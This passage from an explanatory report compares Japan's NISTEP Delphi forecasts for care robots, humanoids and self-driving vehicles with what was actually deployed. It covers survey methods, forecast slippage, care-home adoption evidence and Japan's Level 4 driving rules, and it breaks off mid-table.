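# Japan's NISTEP Delphi forecasts of care robots, humanoids, self-driving vehicles and automated factories, compared with what was deployed

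## How the surveys date future technologies and how the dates can be checked

Japan's science and technology foresight surveys are national questionnaires in which experts estimate when new technologies will arrive. The government has held one about every five years since 1971. The Science and Technology Agency ran the first four, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute set up in 1988, took over with the fifth in 1992. NISTEP surveyed experts for the twelfth and latest round in 2024 and published their forecasts in May 2025. Most of the questions concern fields such as medicine, energy, materials and space, but some deal with humanoids, self-driving vehicles, robotic devices that help older people and their carers, and factories and warehouses that run without workers.

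NISTEP times its surveys to inform the five-year science and technology plans that Japan has drawn up since 1996. The early surveys had a looser purpose, according to NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019), the summary report of the eleventh survey. The government paid for only a small share of Japanese research, and a common picture of the next thirty years gave the people involved a shared sense of direction. The questions were not designed to test forecasting accuracy. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, points out that a single survey may list rival technologies that cannot all succeed, and that panels include some topics as deliberate challenges.

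### One survey round, step by step

The eleventh round, held in 2019, shows the procedure. Seven panels with a total of 74 members wrote 702 topics, each a single sentence describing a future technology or its use. NISTEP then invited online answers from its own network of about 2,000 specialists, from learned societies and business federations, and from more than 100,000 researchers in a national database. Between 20 February and 25 March, 6,697 people answered the first questionnaire. From 16 May to 14 June they could see the collected results and answer the same questions again, and 5,352 did. These counts come from NISTEP's preliminary results, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019).

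The surveys use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the United States. Respondents answer, see the group's answers, and then answer again. They work alone, so senior colleagues can't pressure them, and they can change their minds without losing face. The drawback is that the results reflect the middle of the distribution and obscure the views of a far-sighted minority. In *Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) describe a survey held a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had written comments that pointed to an early breakthrough, but the published result didn't reflect them.

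For each topic, experts in the eleventh round rated how important it was to Japan and how competitive Japan was in it internationally. NISTEP scores these ratings from +2 (very high) to −2 (very low). The experts then gave two dates. *Technical realization* is when the technology works as intended somewhere in the world, for example when a laboratory can see how to build it. *Social realization* is when people in Japan can get it as a product or service or, for some topics, when it is widespread there. For each date, the experts could choose "already realized", "2025 or earlier", a five-year band up to 2046–2050, "2051 or later", "will not be realized" or "don't know".

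Although the surveys have thousands of respondents, far fewer answer on any single topic. In the field of computing and services, 252 experts answered on a topic about natural-language processing and only 60 on one about personal sensor data. The forecast gaps between laboratory and market were also short in that field, at most six years across its 107 topics.

The *forecast year* is the median of the dates, the point by which half of the experts expect the technology. NISTEP prints single years although respondents tick bands, so it has to interpolate. Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. Of 100 experts, 20 choose "2025 or earlier", 50 choose 2026–2030 and 30 choose 2031–2035. The median is the 50th answer. Twenty answers lie before the second band, so the count has to go 30 answers into a band that holds 50:

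forecast year = 2025 + 5 × (50 − 20) / 50 = 2028

How the surveys treat experts who reject a topic matters more than the arithmetic. In the tenth round, only experts who answered "will be realized" gave a year, and Yokoo and Koshiba took the median of those years. This excluded everyone who answered "will not be realized", "don't know" or "already realized". NISTEP describes the eleventh round's dates simply as medians, presumably calculated by the same rule. If 40 experts who all answer "will not be realized" were added to the invented case, the forecast year would stay at 2028. If those 40 were counted as later than everyone else, the midpoint of the 140 answers would fall at the end of 2030. A forecast year is therefore the median answer among experts who expect the topic to be realized, and is best read alongside the share who doubt it will be.

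The twelfth round kept the two waves and the two dates. It covered 836 topics with a horizon of 2055, according to NISTEP's design document, *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024). An eighth field covered social problems that cut across the others, and respondents could pick single topics from any field. They rated Japan's "international advantage", which can include the quality of its institutions, instead of its competitiveness. Kurogi's *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2025) explains that NISTEP built a social perspective into every part of the exercise, which also includes a scan for early signs of change, a study of desirable futures and a set of scenarios.

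Two smaller changes affect the dates. The first answer band became "2030 or earlier", so experts who expected a product in 2025 ticked the same box as those who expected it in 2030. NISTEP also changed how it explained social realization. In 2019 the term mainly meant that a product or service was available, but in 2024 respondents were told to think of when it spreads in Japan, or when people can use it as a facility or piece of equipment. Spreading takes longer, so a later date in the twelfth round doesn't necessarily mean that experts had lost confidence.

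### What the second wave does to a date

In the tenth round, NISTEP based its official results on the first wave alone, to keep the full range of opinion in view, and ran the second wave for reference. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two waves across 932 topics. Repeating the questions changed the median date for about 20% of topics, typically making it two or three years later. For about half of the topics, it also narrowed the range containing the middle half of the answers, mostly to around five years. Dates for social realization moved more than dates for technical realization.

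More than four in five individual dates did not change. Among those that did, dates up to 2020 tended to move two to five years later, and dates after 2030 tended to move earlier, often by five years or more. About one in ten of the respondents who had first answered "already realized", "will not be realized" or "don't know" switched to "will be realized", so their dates counted toward the median for the first time.

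Only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-wave respondents answered the second wave, a return rate of 45%, compared with over 80% in surveys up to the ninth. People who answered once differed from those who answered twice by more than the first wave differed from the second. Some of the change between waves could therefore reflect who answered again. When Yokoo and Koshiba looked only at people who answered both times, the median still moved for 20–30% of topics, so repeating the questionnaire does seem to have an effect of its own.

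Tenth-round dates lean slightly early compared with those from other rounds. The eleventh round went back to reporting the second wave, so a topic's apparent two-year slip between the tenth and eleventh rounds may come entirely from this change in reporting.

### Measuring delay across rounds

Two simple quantities make the rounds easier to compare. The *forecast horizon* is the forecast year minus the year of the survey. The *rate of postponement* measures how fast the date recedes:

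rate of postponement = (later forecast year − earlier forecast year) / (years between the two surveys)

A rate of 0 means the forecast date has not changed. A rate of 1 means the date moves one year later for each year that passes, so the technology stays the same number of years away. A rate above 1 means the technology is getting further away, and a negative rate means experts have moved the date earlier.

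Yokoo's tables include a real example, a system to keep road traffic flowing smoothly in cities. In 1987 experts expected widespread use in 1998. In 1992 they gave 2003 for an identically worded item. The forecast had slipped five years in five years, a rate of 1, so the horizon was 11 years both times. It slipped faster between the first and second rounds, when the date for an earlier version of the item moved from 1983 to 1996 in six years, a rate of about 2.2.

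Such clean comparisons are rare because the wording of the topics keeps changing. Through the seventh round, experts gave one date per topic, and the topic named the stage: *explaining* a phenomenon, *developing* a technology, putting it to *practical use* or bringing it into *widespread use*. The eighth round, in 2005, was the first to ask separately when a technology would work and when society would adopt it. Sample forecasts in NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査の実施について」 参考資料* (2018) give one year per topic through 2001 and two from 2005. The foreword to the eighth-round report, in its Korean edition *2035년의 과학기술*, presents the two dates as part of a complete redesign. A 2001 date for "practical use" falls somewhere between the two later concepts, and no formula converts it to either.

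Forecast dates also depend on which specialists are asked. In the third, fourth and fifth rounds, the same topic, on stopping cancer from spreading, appeared in both the medical and life science fields. The paired forecasts were 1999 and 2003 in the third round, 2002 and 2005 in the fourth, and 2007 and 2011 in the fifth. The wording and survey year were the same within each pair, so the gaps of three or four years came purely from asking different specialists. Differences of that size between rounds therefore deserve little weight.

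The mix of respondents has also changed. Between the ninth and eleventh rounds, the share of responses from academic institutions rose from 47% to 67%, while the share from company employees and others outside universities and public institutes fell from 38% to 15%. Academics may know better than anyone when a robot will work, but with fewer respondents from industry, the forecasts may be less accurate about whether nursing homes will buy one.

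Importance scores are even harder to compare across rounds, so a topic's rank within its round is a safer guide than its raw score. The early rounds used an index whose averages ranged from about 60 to 72, the tenth used a scale from 1 to 4 without a neutral answer, and the eleventh used a scale from −2 to +2. Events can also change scores when the scale stays the same. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports that a portable sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 in 2019 and 1.44 in a follow-up in 2021, after the pandemic had begun. The top score for any topic then rose from 1.57 in 2021 to 1.95 in the twelfth round.

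### How NISTEP has graded its old forecasts

During the ninth round, twelve expert panels rated each topic from the first five rounds as realized, partly realized or not realized as of the end of 2009. About 70% had been at least partly realized. Topics on the environment, safety, health and life science were realized most often, and those on transport and energy least often. The panels most often blamed technical problems when a topic had not been realized. For transport and other infrastructure, they also blamed cost, sometimes more often than technical problems.

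The 70% figure does not measure whether the forecast dates were accurate. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2008 counted as a success, and a topic forecast for 2015 could count as unrealized in 2009, before its forecast year.

A second set of figures removes part of the problem because each round was assessed after about twenty years. The Institute for Future Engineering, a research body that works for the ministry, collected these figures in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*.

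| Survey round | Year rated | Realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came true in full fell in every round, from 28% to 10%. The combined share that came true in full or in part changed little, from 64% for the first round to 68% for the fifth, because the share that came true only in part rose.

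How much that column overstates the forecasts' accuracy depends on how much credit a partly realized topic gets. With half credit, the score falls from 46% in the first round to 39% in the fifth, but with no credit it falls by almost two thirds. The "partly realized" rating is also loose, because it covers both topics of which some element came true and topics that came true on one reading but not on another. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth round as arriving more than five years early, and the panels had rated all of them "partly realized". They include space tourism around the Earth and artificial intelligence that mimics human thought, though few people in 2009 would have said that either had arrived.

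Some of the decline comes from harder questions rather than worse forecasting. The Institute for Future Engineering found that topics about widespread use grew from 19% of the first round to 27% of the fifth. Such topics depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so they tend to end up in the middle column. Topics that experts expected soon, which come true more often, fell from 24% to under 2%.

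NISTEP returned to the subject in August 2023 with Research Material 330, Kurogi and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes its commissioned evaluation of rounds five to seven. The evaluation covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh round, 384 that had appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the earlier panels had marked as unrealized. Where the seventh round had raised the target of an older topic, the evaluation used the harder version. Staff first searched press releases and news reports for evidence, then consulted NISTEP's expert network on the doubtful cases, and specialists in each field decided the final ratings.

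The result was again about 70% realized or partly realized, a respectable rate for a set of topics that included old failures and raised targets. The institute's account lists categories for the causes of failure (technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology, weak demand) but gives no counts for them and no rates by field, so it cannot show whether transport had recovered from its poor result in 2010. Press releases are also better evidence that a machine exists than that anyone uses it, which is a real weakness when checking forecasts about robots.

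Each robotics forecast is judged on both its date and its wording, and receives one of four verdicts. A forecast is *realized* if everything in the topic's sentence is true in Japan, even if the forecast year has not arrived. It is *partly realized* if only some of the named functions exist, or if the service runs in only a few places when the topic describes general use. It is *missed* if the forecast year is 2026 or earlier and the technology is not even partly realized by the end of 2026, and *not yet due* if the year is 2027 or later and the technology has not yet appeared. Dates for technical realization require only a working example somewhere in the world. Dates for social realization require a product or service that people in Japan can obtain, so a demonstration with invited users does not count.

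## Care robots, household robots and humanoids

Experts in the fourth (1987) and fifth (1992) rounds gave middling importance scores, 57 and 55 out of 100, to a household artificial intelligence that would check the health of older and disabled people. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, found the topic by searching NISTEP's database of about 10,000 past topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. The search also found an early companion technology, a chip that understands emotions. Its score fell from 64 in 1997 to 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005, and by the ninth round the surveys had no AI topics.

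Interest in ageing continued after that dip. Omoe, Ito and colleagues (2007) used the eighth round's results in *2025年に目指すべき社会の姿* to picture Japan in 2025 as an "age of lifelong health" and to identify the technologies it would need. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), the ninth round's panels chose their topics around four "grand challenges", one of which was a successful model of a healthy ageing society.

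The number of AI topics then rose again quickly, from 6 in the tenth round to 29 in the eleventh and 44 in the twelfth. One topic in both of the last two rounds, technology that detects when something goes wrong in the home of an older or disabled person, scored 85 for importance in the eleventh round (2019) and 81 in the twelfth. Another twelfth-round topic, a personal AI that acts as home doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary, scored 76. A keyword search like this misses any robot topic that doesn't mention AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa also list importance scores without forecast years, so their list is good evidence of what the panels cared about but can't show whether dates slipped.

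Koiwai reports that the five topics experts rated most important in the latest round concern battery recycling, urban flooding, failing river embankments, intrusions into control systems and weather forecasting, rather than robots.

### The dated forecasts

The table gives the forecast dates for technical and social realization from the tenth and eleventh rounds. Horizons run from the year of the questionnaire, 2014 or 2019, and outcomes are judged as of the end of 2026.

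| Survey round | Topic, shortened | Technical / social | Horizon (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | Wearable monitoring devices spread among consumers, including people with dementia who wander | 2020 / 2022 | 6 / 8 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Care and communication robots can move faster in contact with people and stay safe | 2020 / 2025 | 6 / 11 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Robots or synthetic sales staff serve customers in all but some high-end shops | 2021 / 2025 | 7 / 11 | Partly realized |
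| Tenth | Robots or computers offer Japanese-style hospitality (*omotenashi*) in real services | 2025 / 2025 | 11 / 11 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Life-size personal or telepresence robots commonly shop or meet people for their owner | 2025 / 2028 | 11 / 14 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Families remotely operate intelligent robots that support older or mildly disabled relatives | 2025 / 2030 | 11 / 16 | Partly realized (technical); not yet due (social) |
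| Eleventh | Dialogue technology communicates with people without seeming unnatural | 2028 / 2030 | 9 / 11 | Realized early |
| Eleventh | Robotic devices support older people's cognition and movement, with slow self-driving mobility | 2028 / 2030 | 9 / 11 | Partly realized |
| Eleventh | Life-size personal or telepresence robots that shop or meet people for their owner are developed and spread | 2029 / 2031 | 10 / 12 | Partly realized |
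| Eleventh | Society agrees on how people and machines should live together, with new laws | 2035 / 2035 | 16 / 16 | Not yet due |

Most of the "partly realized" verdicts are generous. The topic on robots in shops describes near-universal use, but only some shops in Japan have them. Watches that detect falls are common, but the topic also covered people with dementia who wander, and few of them wear such a device. For telepresence, the best Japanese example is a Tokyo café that opened in 2021, where disabled people serve customers through robots they operate from home. These robots let people meet from a distance, but they aren't life-size or common.

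The *omotenashi* topic has no gap between laboratory and use. NISTEP's *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測* (2015) records that respondents thought it would require sensing the surroundings, inferring emotions, and judgement flexible enough to smooth over an awkward moment. The topic also required an explanation of how hospitality works, which is itself a research question. Restaurants now use wheeled robots to carry food, but that is only a small part of what the topic describes.

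Natural conversation is the only clear case in which the forecast was too late. The 242 experts who answered in 2019 expected it in 2028 and 2030, the same dates they gave for robotic support for older people. ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of 2022, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa describe its dialogue as natural enough to feel like talking to a person. By that description, the technical date of 2028 was more than five years too late.

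### The two eleventh-round robot topics

The topic on robotic support covers devices that help older people and people with mild disabilities think and move well enough to live independently. It also covers self-driving technology for those devices and for robots that travel short distances at low speed. The 175 experts who answered rated its importance at 1.47 on the scale from −2 to +2, joint fourth among the 107 topics in the field of computing and services. They rated Japan's competitiveness at 0.78, the second-highest score in the field.

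The 167 experts who considered life-size personal robots gave them 0.50 for importance, the lowest score of the nine topics on robotics and connected devices. Respondents placed far more importance on robots that would keep older people independent than on a robot that would run errands for its owner.

NISTEP also asked what policies each topic would need. Experts could choose several, and the table compares the main answers for the two stages. (For technical realization, the funding option was research spending; for social realization, it was business subsidies.)

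| Measure | Older people's robots: technical | Older people's robots: social | Personal robots: technical | Personal robots: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and securing people | 70% | 66% | 51% | 49% |
| Research spending or business subsidies | 77% | 67% | 63% | 49% |
| Research facilities or business environment | 69% | 67% | 57% | 58% |
| Regulation | 52% | 75% | 42% | 59% |
| Ethical, legal and social issues | 36% | 52% | 33% | 44% |

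The share of experts choosing regulation for older people's robots rises by 23 percentage points between the two stages, to the highest level of any robotics topic in the group. Some of this probably concerns roads and pavements, since the topic includes self-driving vehicles. Still, experts who thought new rules, subsidies and a better business environment were all necessary allowed only two years for all three, which looks very short. In the tenth round, the average gap was 3.8 years for service robots and five years for the topic on remotely operated support.

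### How far one forecast slipped

Only the topic on life-size robots has near-identical wording in both rounds. Its rate of postponement, the years of delay per year that passed, is:

technical: (2029 − 2025) / (2019 − 2014) = 0.8

social: (2031 − 2028) / (2019 − 2014) = 0.6

At face value, the technology came only one year closer in five years, and general use came two years closer. However, the switch from first-wave to second-wave results between these rounds could account for two or three years of the slip. The forecast would then have slipped by 0.2–0.4 years per year for the technology and 0–0.2 for general use. The wording also changed slightly, from robots that make such errands common to the robots' "development and spread". The forecast did slip, but one pair of dates is not enough to show that household robots are always ten years away.

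The tenth- and eleventh-round topics on robots for older people describe different machines, so it would be a mistake to calculate a rate from them. The tenth-round topic covers robots operated by a relative, while the eleventh-round topic covers devices that assist the older person directly and partly drive themselves. Both have a social date of 2030, but this isn't evidence that the forecast was stable.

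### Subsidies and priority fields

In November 2012 Japan's economy and health ministries published a list of priority fields for robots in care, which they revised in 2014 and 2017. The 2017 list covered 13 types of device in six fields: lifting and transfer, mobility, toileting, bathing, monitoring and communication, and support for care work.

From fiscal 2013 to 2017, the government spent 11.1 billion yen on developing care robots. According to the economy ministry's *「ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業」研究開発プロジェクトの概要* (2019), companies had held back because they couldn't see a market, the devices needed special care in development, and users' views rarely reached developers. In response, the ministry chose fields by need, used successive reviews to push projects towards lower cost and easier use, and then helped homes buy the resulting devices.

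This programme was meant to produce equipment, and nobody running it expected an artificial carer. Just before the first subsidized products went on sale in 2015, the NLI Research Institute warned that the term "care robot" made people imagine autonomous machines that could take over care completely. None of the products then appearing was such a machine. The ministry itself preferred the term "robotic care devices".

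Later programmes shifted from inventing devices towards proving that they worked and getting them adopted. According to the economy ministry's final evaluation (2022), the fiscal 2018–2020 programme added safety standards and measurements of effect to help spread devices that already existed. In 2020 the Mitsubishi Research Institute was still examining how many devices the subsidies had produced and how care homes were using them. A third programme began in fiscal 2021.

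The Japan Research Institute (2024) studied the case for adding functional training, meals and nutrition, and daily life with dementia to the list of fields, and the ministries adopted these additions in June 2024. The revised list took effect in April 2025 and has nine fields and 16 types of device. Much of it is now software and sensors, so a care home can more easily count as a user of "care technology", and such counts are weaker evidence that care homes use robots.

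### What care homes use

Adoption depends heavily on the type of device. In the health ministry's survey for fiscal 2022, about 30% of residential facilities had monitoring devices, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up. Only about 10% had lifting aids, which include machines that take a resident's weight and supports that care workers wear. A similar share had bathing aids. These figures count facilities that own at least one device, so they overstate how many residents the devices help.

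*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared staffing in Japanese nursing homes with and without robots. Homes that buy robots may already be better run or shorter of staff, which would skew a simple comparison. To avoid this, the economists used regional differences in subsidies, which affect a home's chance of buying a robot but are outside its control. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists interpreted as a sign of a lighter workload.

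The method assumes that subsidies affect staffing only through robots. If regions with generous robot subsidies also did more to help homes recruit, the estimate would be too favourable. A later study by the three economists followed the same homes over time and again found higher employment and better retention alongside robots. The link was strongest for monitoring devices. Homes with robots also used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure sores. These findings are associations, but they make it hard to argue that the devices are useless or push carers out of work.

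*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by contrast, describes how three robots created work for staff at a nursing home in Kanagawa, where the anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork. The home tried out a lifting robot called Hug, the robotic seal Paro and SoftBank's humanoid Pepper. Staff gave up on Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would have spent with residents. Paro calmed some people, but one resident became so attached to it that staff had to manage the attachment. Pepper led exercise sessions with a care worker standing beside it to repeat its instructions and copy its movements. Workers also had to move, clean, start, explain and put away all three machines.

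Wright studied one home during a trial, which is a poor time to judge a device because staff are still learning to use it. The economists' data cover far more homes, including some that already used their equipment routinely. Differences between the devices also help reconcile the two accounts. A bed sensor stays in place and saves a worker a walk at night, whereas a lifting robot needs someone to fetch it, position it and stay with the resident throughout. In the economists' later study, the largest gains came from devices like bed sensors, which Wright's home was not testing and which homes buy most.

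After more than a decade of subsidies, the evidence on individual devices still has gaps. In *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*, the Japan Research Institute (2025) reviewed at length the known effects of each device category, then interviewed care providers to find out which effects would persuade them to buy. It would have made sense to find out what providers wanted much earlier.

### Humanoids, from ASIMO to AIREC

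Japan's best-known humanoids never became household helpers. Honda presented ASIMO in 2000 and developed it until 2018. It could walk, run and climb stairs, but Honda used it only for demonstrations, the last in March 2022. SoftBank began selling Pepper, a cheaper robot on wheels, to consumers in 2015. It was marketed as a robot to talk to, about seven years before software could sustain a conversation. SoftBank made about 27,000 and stopped production in 2020 amid weak demand.

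AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University that weighs about 150 kilograms, is designed for the physical work of care. Reuters reported in February 2025 that it could roll a person onto their side, a movement carers use to change incontinence pads or prevent pressure sores. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, expected it to be ready for care and medical facilities around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen.

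Sugano's date matches the eleventh round's date for the social realization of robots for older people, but this doesn't confirm the forecast. That topic requires only devices that support thinking and movement, and simpler products already do some of this. A general-purpose humanoid that can safely handle a frail person is much harder to build. A successful demonstration in 2025 shows that one movement is possible, but it is little evidence that a robot could work a night shift caring for forty residents.

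### Technology, cost or the organization of care

Technical difficulties explain much of the delay in robots that touch people. In a commentary in NISTEP's tenth-round report, the engineer Yoshiki Shimomura explained that a factory is built around its robots, while a home or care facility is full of irregular spaces and varied tasks. Shimomura expected most of the cost to come from software for complex movement and for interaction with people. Survey respondents nevertheless rated service-robot topics as fairly certain to succeed. Their confidence now looks misplaced for physically handling people, but not for sensing or conversation.

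The hardware may also have lagged. The Economic Research Institute of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry (2021), in *サービスロボットの市場発展および産業の成長に関する調査研究委員会*, observed that companies kept announcing prototypes and starting service-robot businesses, many of which closed without creating a large market. It asked whether motors and other drive systems had failed to keep up with AI. This was only a research question, but it fits what happened next, when conversation arrived early and safe lifting lagged behind.

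Cost alone is a weaker explanation. It would matter a great deal for AIREC, and Shimomura had already warned that robots would fail as a business if developers simply passed on their software costs. But public money was available for both lifting aids and sensors, and homes chose sensors about three times as often. The lower price of sensors explains some of that gap, but it doesn't explain why a home that already has a lifting robot would leave it in a cupboard.

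For devices that already work, the organization of care seems to matter most. Sensors fit into night staff's existing patrols, and from 2021 the health ministry let some nursing homes run with fewer night staff if every resident had a sensor. The 75% of experts who chose regulation in 2019 were right about that. No comparable change makes a lifting robot worth the trouble, because a worker must still be in the room. Whether a home keeps using a device depends on whose work it removes, which a forecast of when the device will be available doesn't cover.

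## Self-driving vehicles

Forecasts of self-driving cars can refer to different levels of automation. Engineers usually grade these by what the human still has to do, on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system drives within set limits, such as a particular route or maximum speed, and nobody needs to take over because it can stop safely by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would work anywhere a person can drive.

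For an ageing country, the important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A vehicle below Level 4 still needs a driver, so it can't relieve a shortage of bus drivers or take older people to the shops after they have given up driving.

### From supervised cars to driverless services

The surveys have covered road traffic since 1971. By the tenth round, they had topics on cars that exchange radio signals to avoid collisions and cars that drive under supervision. The eleventh included Levels 4 and 5. The table gives the main road topics from these two rounds. It has no dates from the twelfth round, so it cannot show whether experts have changed their forecasts again since 2019.

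| Survey round | Topic, shortened | Technical / social | Horizon (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | Roadside sensors and car-to-car signals prevent collisions, for example at blind junctions | 2020 / 2023 | 6 / 9 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Car-to-car signals prevent such collisions | 2020 / 2025 | 6 / 11 | Partly realized |
| Tenth | Cars drive themselves on suitable roads under the driver's supervision | 2020 / 2025 | 6 / 11 | Realized early |
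| Tenth | Older people can travel alone from door to door on a seamless transport system | 2023 / 2030 | 9 / 16 | Partly realized (technical); not yet due (social) |
| Eleventh | The same door-to-door system | 2028 / 2031 | 9 / 12 | Partly realized (technical); not yet due (social) |
| Eleventh | Level 4 passenger services in cities | 2025 / 2029 | 6 / 10 | Realized early (technical); depends on the standard (social) |
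| Eleventh | Self-driving vehicles and drones sustain regional public transport and transform logistics | 2027 / 2031 | 8 / 12 | Partly realized |
| Eleventh | City-wide traffic control that locates every person and vehicle in real time | 2027 / 2030 | 8 / 11 | Not yet due |
| Eleventh | A live map of cars, bicycles and pedestrians helps traffic merge, plans routes and sets tolls | 2028 / 2032 | 9 / 13 | Not yet due |
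| Eleventh | Level 5: the system drives everywhere | 2030 / 2034 | 11 / 15 | Not yet due |

Supervised driving arrived well before 2025, the year by which the 84 experts who answered had expected it to be generally available. In 2016 Nissan began selling cars in Japan that could follow a single motorway lane, and in 2019 it added a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. Both systems are Level 2, and the forecast topic required only that level.

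The collision topics have done less well. Since 2015, Toyota has sold cars that exchange signals with each other and with roadside equipment, but the warnings work only when the other car or the junction has a compatible radio, and most don't.

These tenth-round dates are less precise than they look, because respondents evidently preferred round years. In the infrastructure chapter of NISTEP's tenth-round report, all 34 topics with a technical date of 2020 or earlier have exactly 2020, and 53 of the 93 topics have a social date of exactly 2025. "2020 / 2025" is best read as "in about five years, and in about ten". The two collision topics also suggest this imprecision, since they are almost the same but their social dates differ by two years.

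Only the door-to-door topic has the same wording in both rounds. It doesn't mention self-driving cars, but a vehicle that needs no driver is an obvious way to provide such journeys. Its rate of postponement is:

technical: (2028 − 2023) / (2019 − 2014) = 1.0

social: (2031 − 2030) / (2019 − 2014) = 0.2

The technology therefore came no closer in five years. Adjusting by two or three years for the switch from first-wave to second-wave results lowers the technical rate to 0.4–0.6 and makes the social rate slightly negative, so experts may not have pushed back their forecasts for everyday use.

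The same calculation can't be made for self-driving cars because the forecast topic changed from Level 2 automation in the tenth round to Level 4 in the eleventh. The respondents' expertise also differed. Only 5% of those who answered on supervised driving in the tenth round rated their expertise as high, compared with 34% of those who answered on Level 4 in the eleventh. The shift away from industry respondents was also marked in this field, with the share from outside universities and public institutes falling from 43% to 24%.

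### A Level 4 topic that described Level 3

In the eleventh round, NISTEP defined Level 4 as a system that performs all driving operations while "the driver responds appropriately" to its requests to intervene, which is normally the definition of Level 3. Some of the 62 respondents may have pictured a car with no driver and others a car with a driver on standby, so the median forecast of 2029 may combine the two.

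A Level 3 car is much easier to put on the road than a driverless taxi, so this ambiguity probably made the forecast dates earlier. The Level 5 topic did not have this ambiguity, and its dates are five years later at both stages.

Even on the stricter reading, the technical date of 2025 was slightly too late. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and to anyone in San Francisco in 2024. Those services count towards the technical date but not the social one.

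### What politicians and carmakers promised for 2020

The experts' forecasts were much more cautious than the announcements by Nissan and the government. In 2013 Nissan said it would be ready to sell several self-driving models by 2020. In October 2015 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a science conference in Kyoto that self-driving cars would be running in Tokyo in 2020, the year planned for the Olympics. The government's 2017 roadmap aimed for Level 3 driving on motorways and driverless services in limited areas by about 2020, and for Level 4 private cars on motorways by 2025.

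Honda came closest to the motorway target. In March 2021 it launched the Legend, the first Level 3 car available anywhere, which could drive itself in motorway traffic jams. Honda offered only 100, on lease. Nissan's 2020 cars still needed constant supervision.

In her commentary on cars for the tenth round's infrastructure report, Kayoko Hara had already explained why the targets looked doubtful. She wrote that the technology could advance by 2030, but that how it would come into everyday use was still unclear. If the final stage was a road system in which every vehicle was driverless, she found it very hard to say which stages should come before it. She also saw a technical and social gap between a car that brakes to avoid a collision and one that drives itself under supervision. One of her few concrete recommendations was to hold trials that helped the public understand the technology.

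In August 2021, during the Paralympics, a self-driving Toyota shuttle with operators on board hit a visually impaired judo competitor at a crossing in the Olympic village. The athlete had to withdraw from his event, and Toyota suspended the service for several days. Its president, Akio Toyoda, said the accident showed that self-driving vehicles were not yet realistic on ordinary roads.

### The law and the first services

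In 2019, 85% of experts said the social realization of both Level 4 and Level 5 driving would require regulation, and about 60% said it would require addressing ethical, legal and social issues. The share choosing regulation was the highest for any of the 95 topics in the transport field, ahead of flying cars at 80%.

In May 2019, while the second questionnaire was still open, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 3 driving from April 2020. A 2022 amendment has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, six years before the date the experts had forecast. An operator submits a plan to the prefecture's public safety commission and appoints someone to supervise the vehicles, either on board or from a control room.

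The first service to use the new law opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. Small electric carts carry passengers along about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour. That October, one cart touched an unattended bicycle beside the path. The operator stopped the service until the following March while engineers improved the software that recognizes obstacles.

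Larger vehicles followed. In December 2024 a bus company in Matsuyama, a city of about half a million people, began a regular Level 4 service between a railway station and the port, less than a kilometre away. In early 2025 a medium-sized bus started running at Level 4 in Hitachi, north of Tokyo, on about six kilometres of busway that was also once a railway line.

Driverless taxis have been less successful. In October 2023 Honda and General Motors announced a driverless taxi service for central Tokyo, to start in early 2026 with vehicles from GM's subsidiary Cruise. That month a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, which ended the Tokyo plan. Waymo began mapping Tokyo in 2025 with human drivers.

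In March 2025, the government began reserving a lane at night on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway for trials of self-driving trucks. The start-up T2 began paid deliveries between the Tokyo and Osaka regions that summer, with a driver supervising, and planned to reach Level 4 in fiscal 2027.

### One route or the whole country

By spring 2025, two years after the law took effect, only about ten sites had permission for Level 4. The government had aimed for around 50 by the end of fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. Most of the approved routes were short, and some ran on roads closed to other cars.

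The verdict on a forecast therefore depends heavily on how much service counts. The table applies two standards to three predictions.

| Prediction | One fixed route is enough | Widespread use is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 passenger services in cities by 2029 | Realized about five years early | Partly realized |
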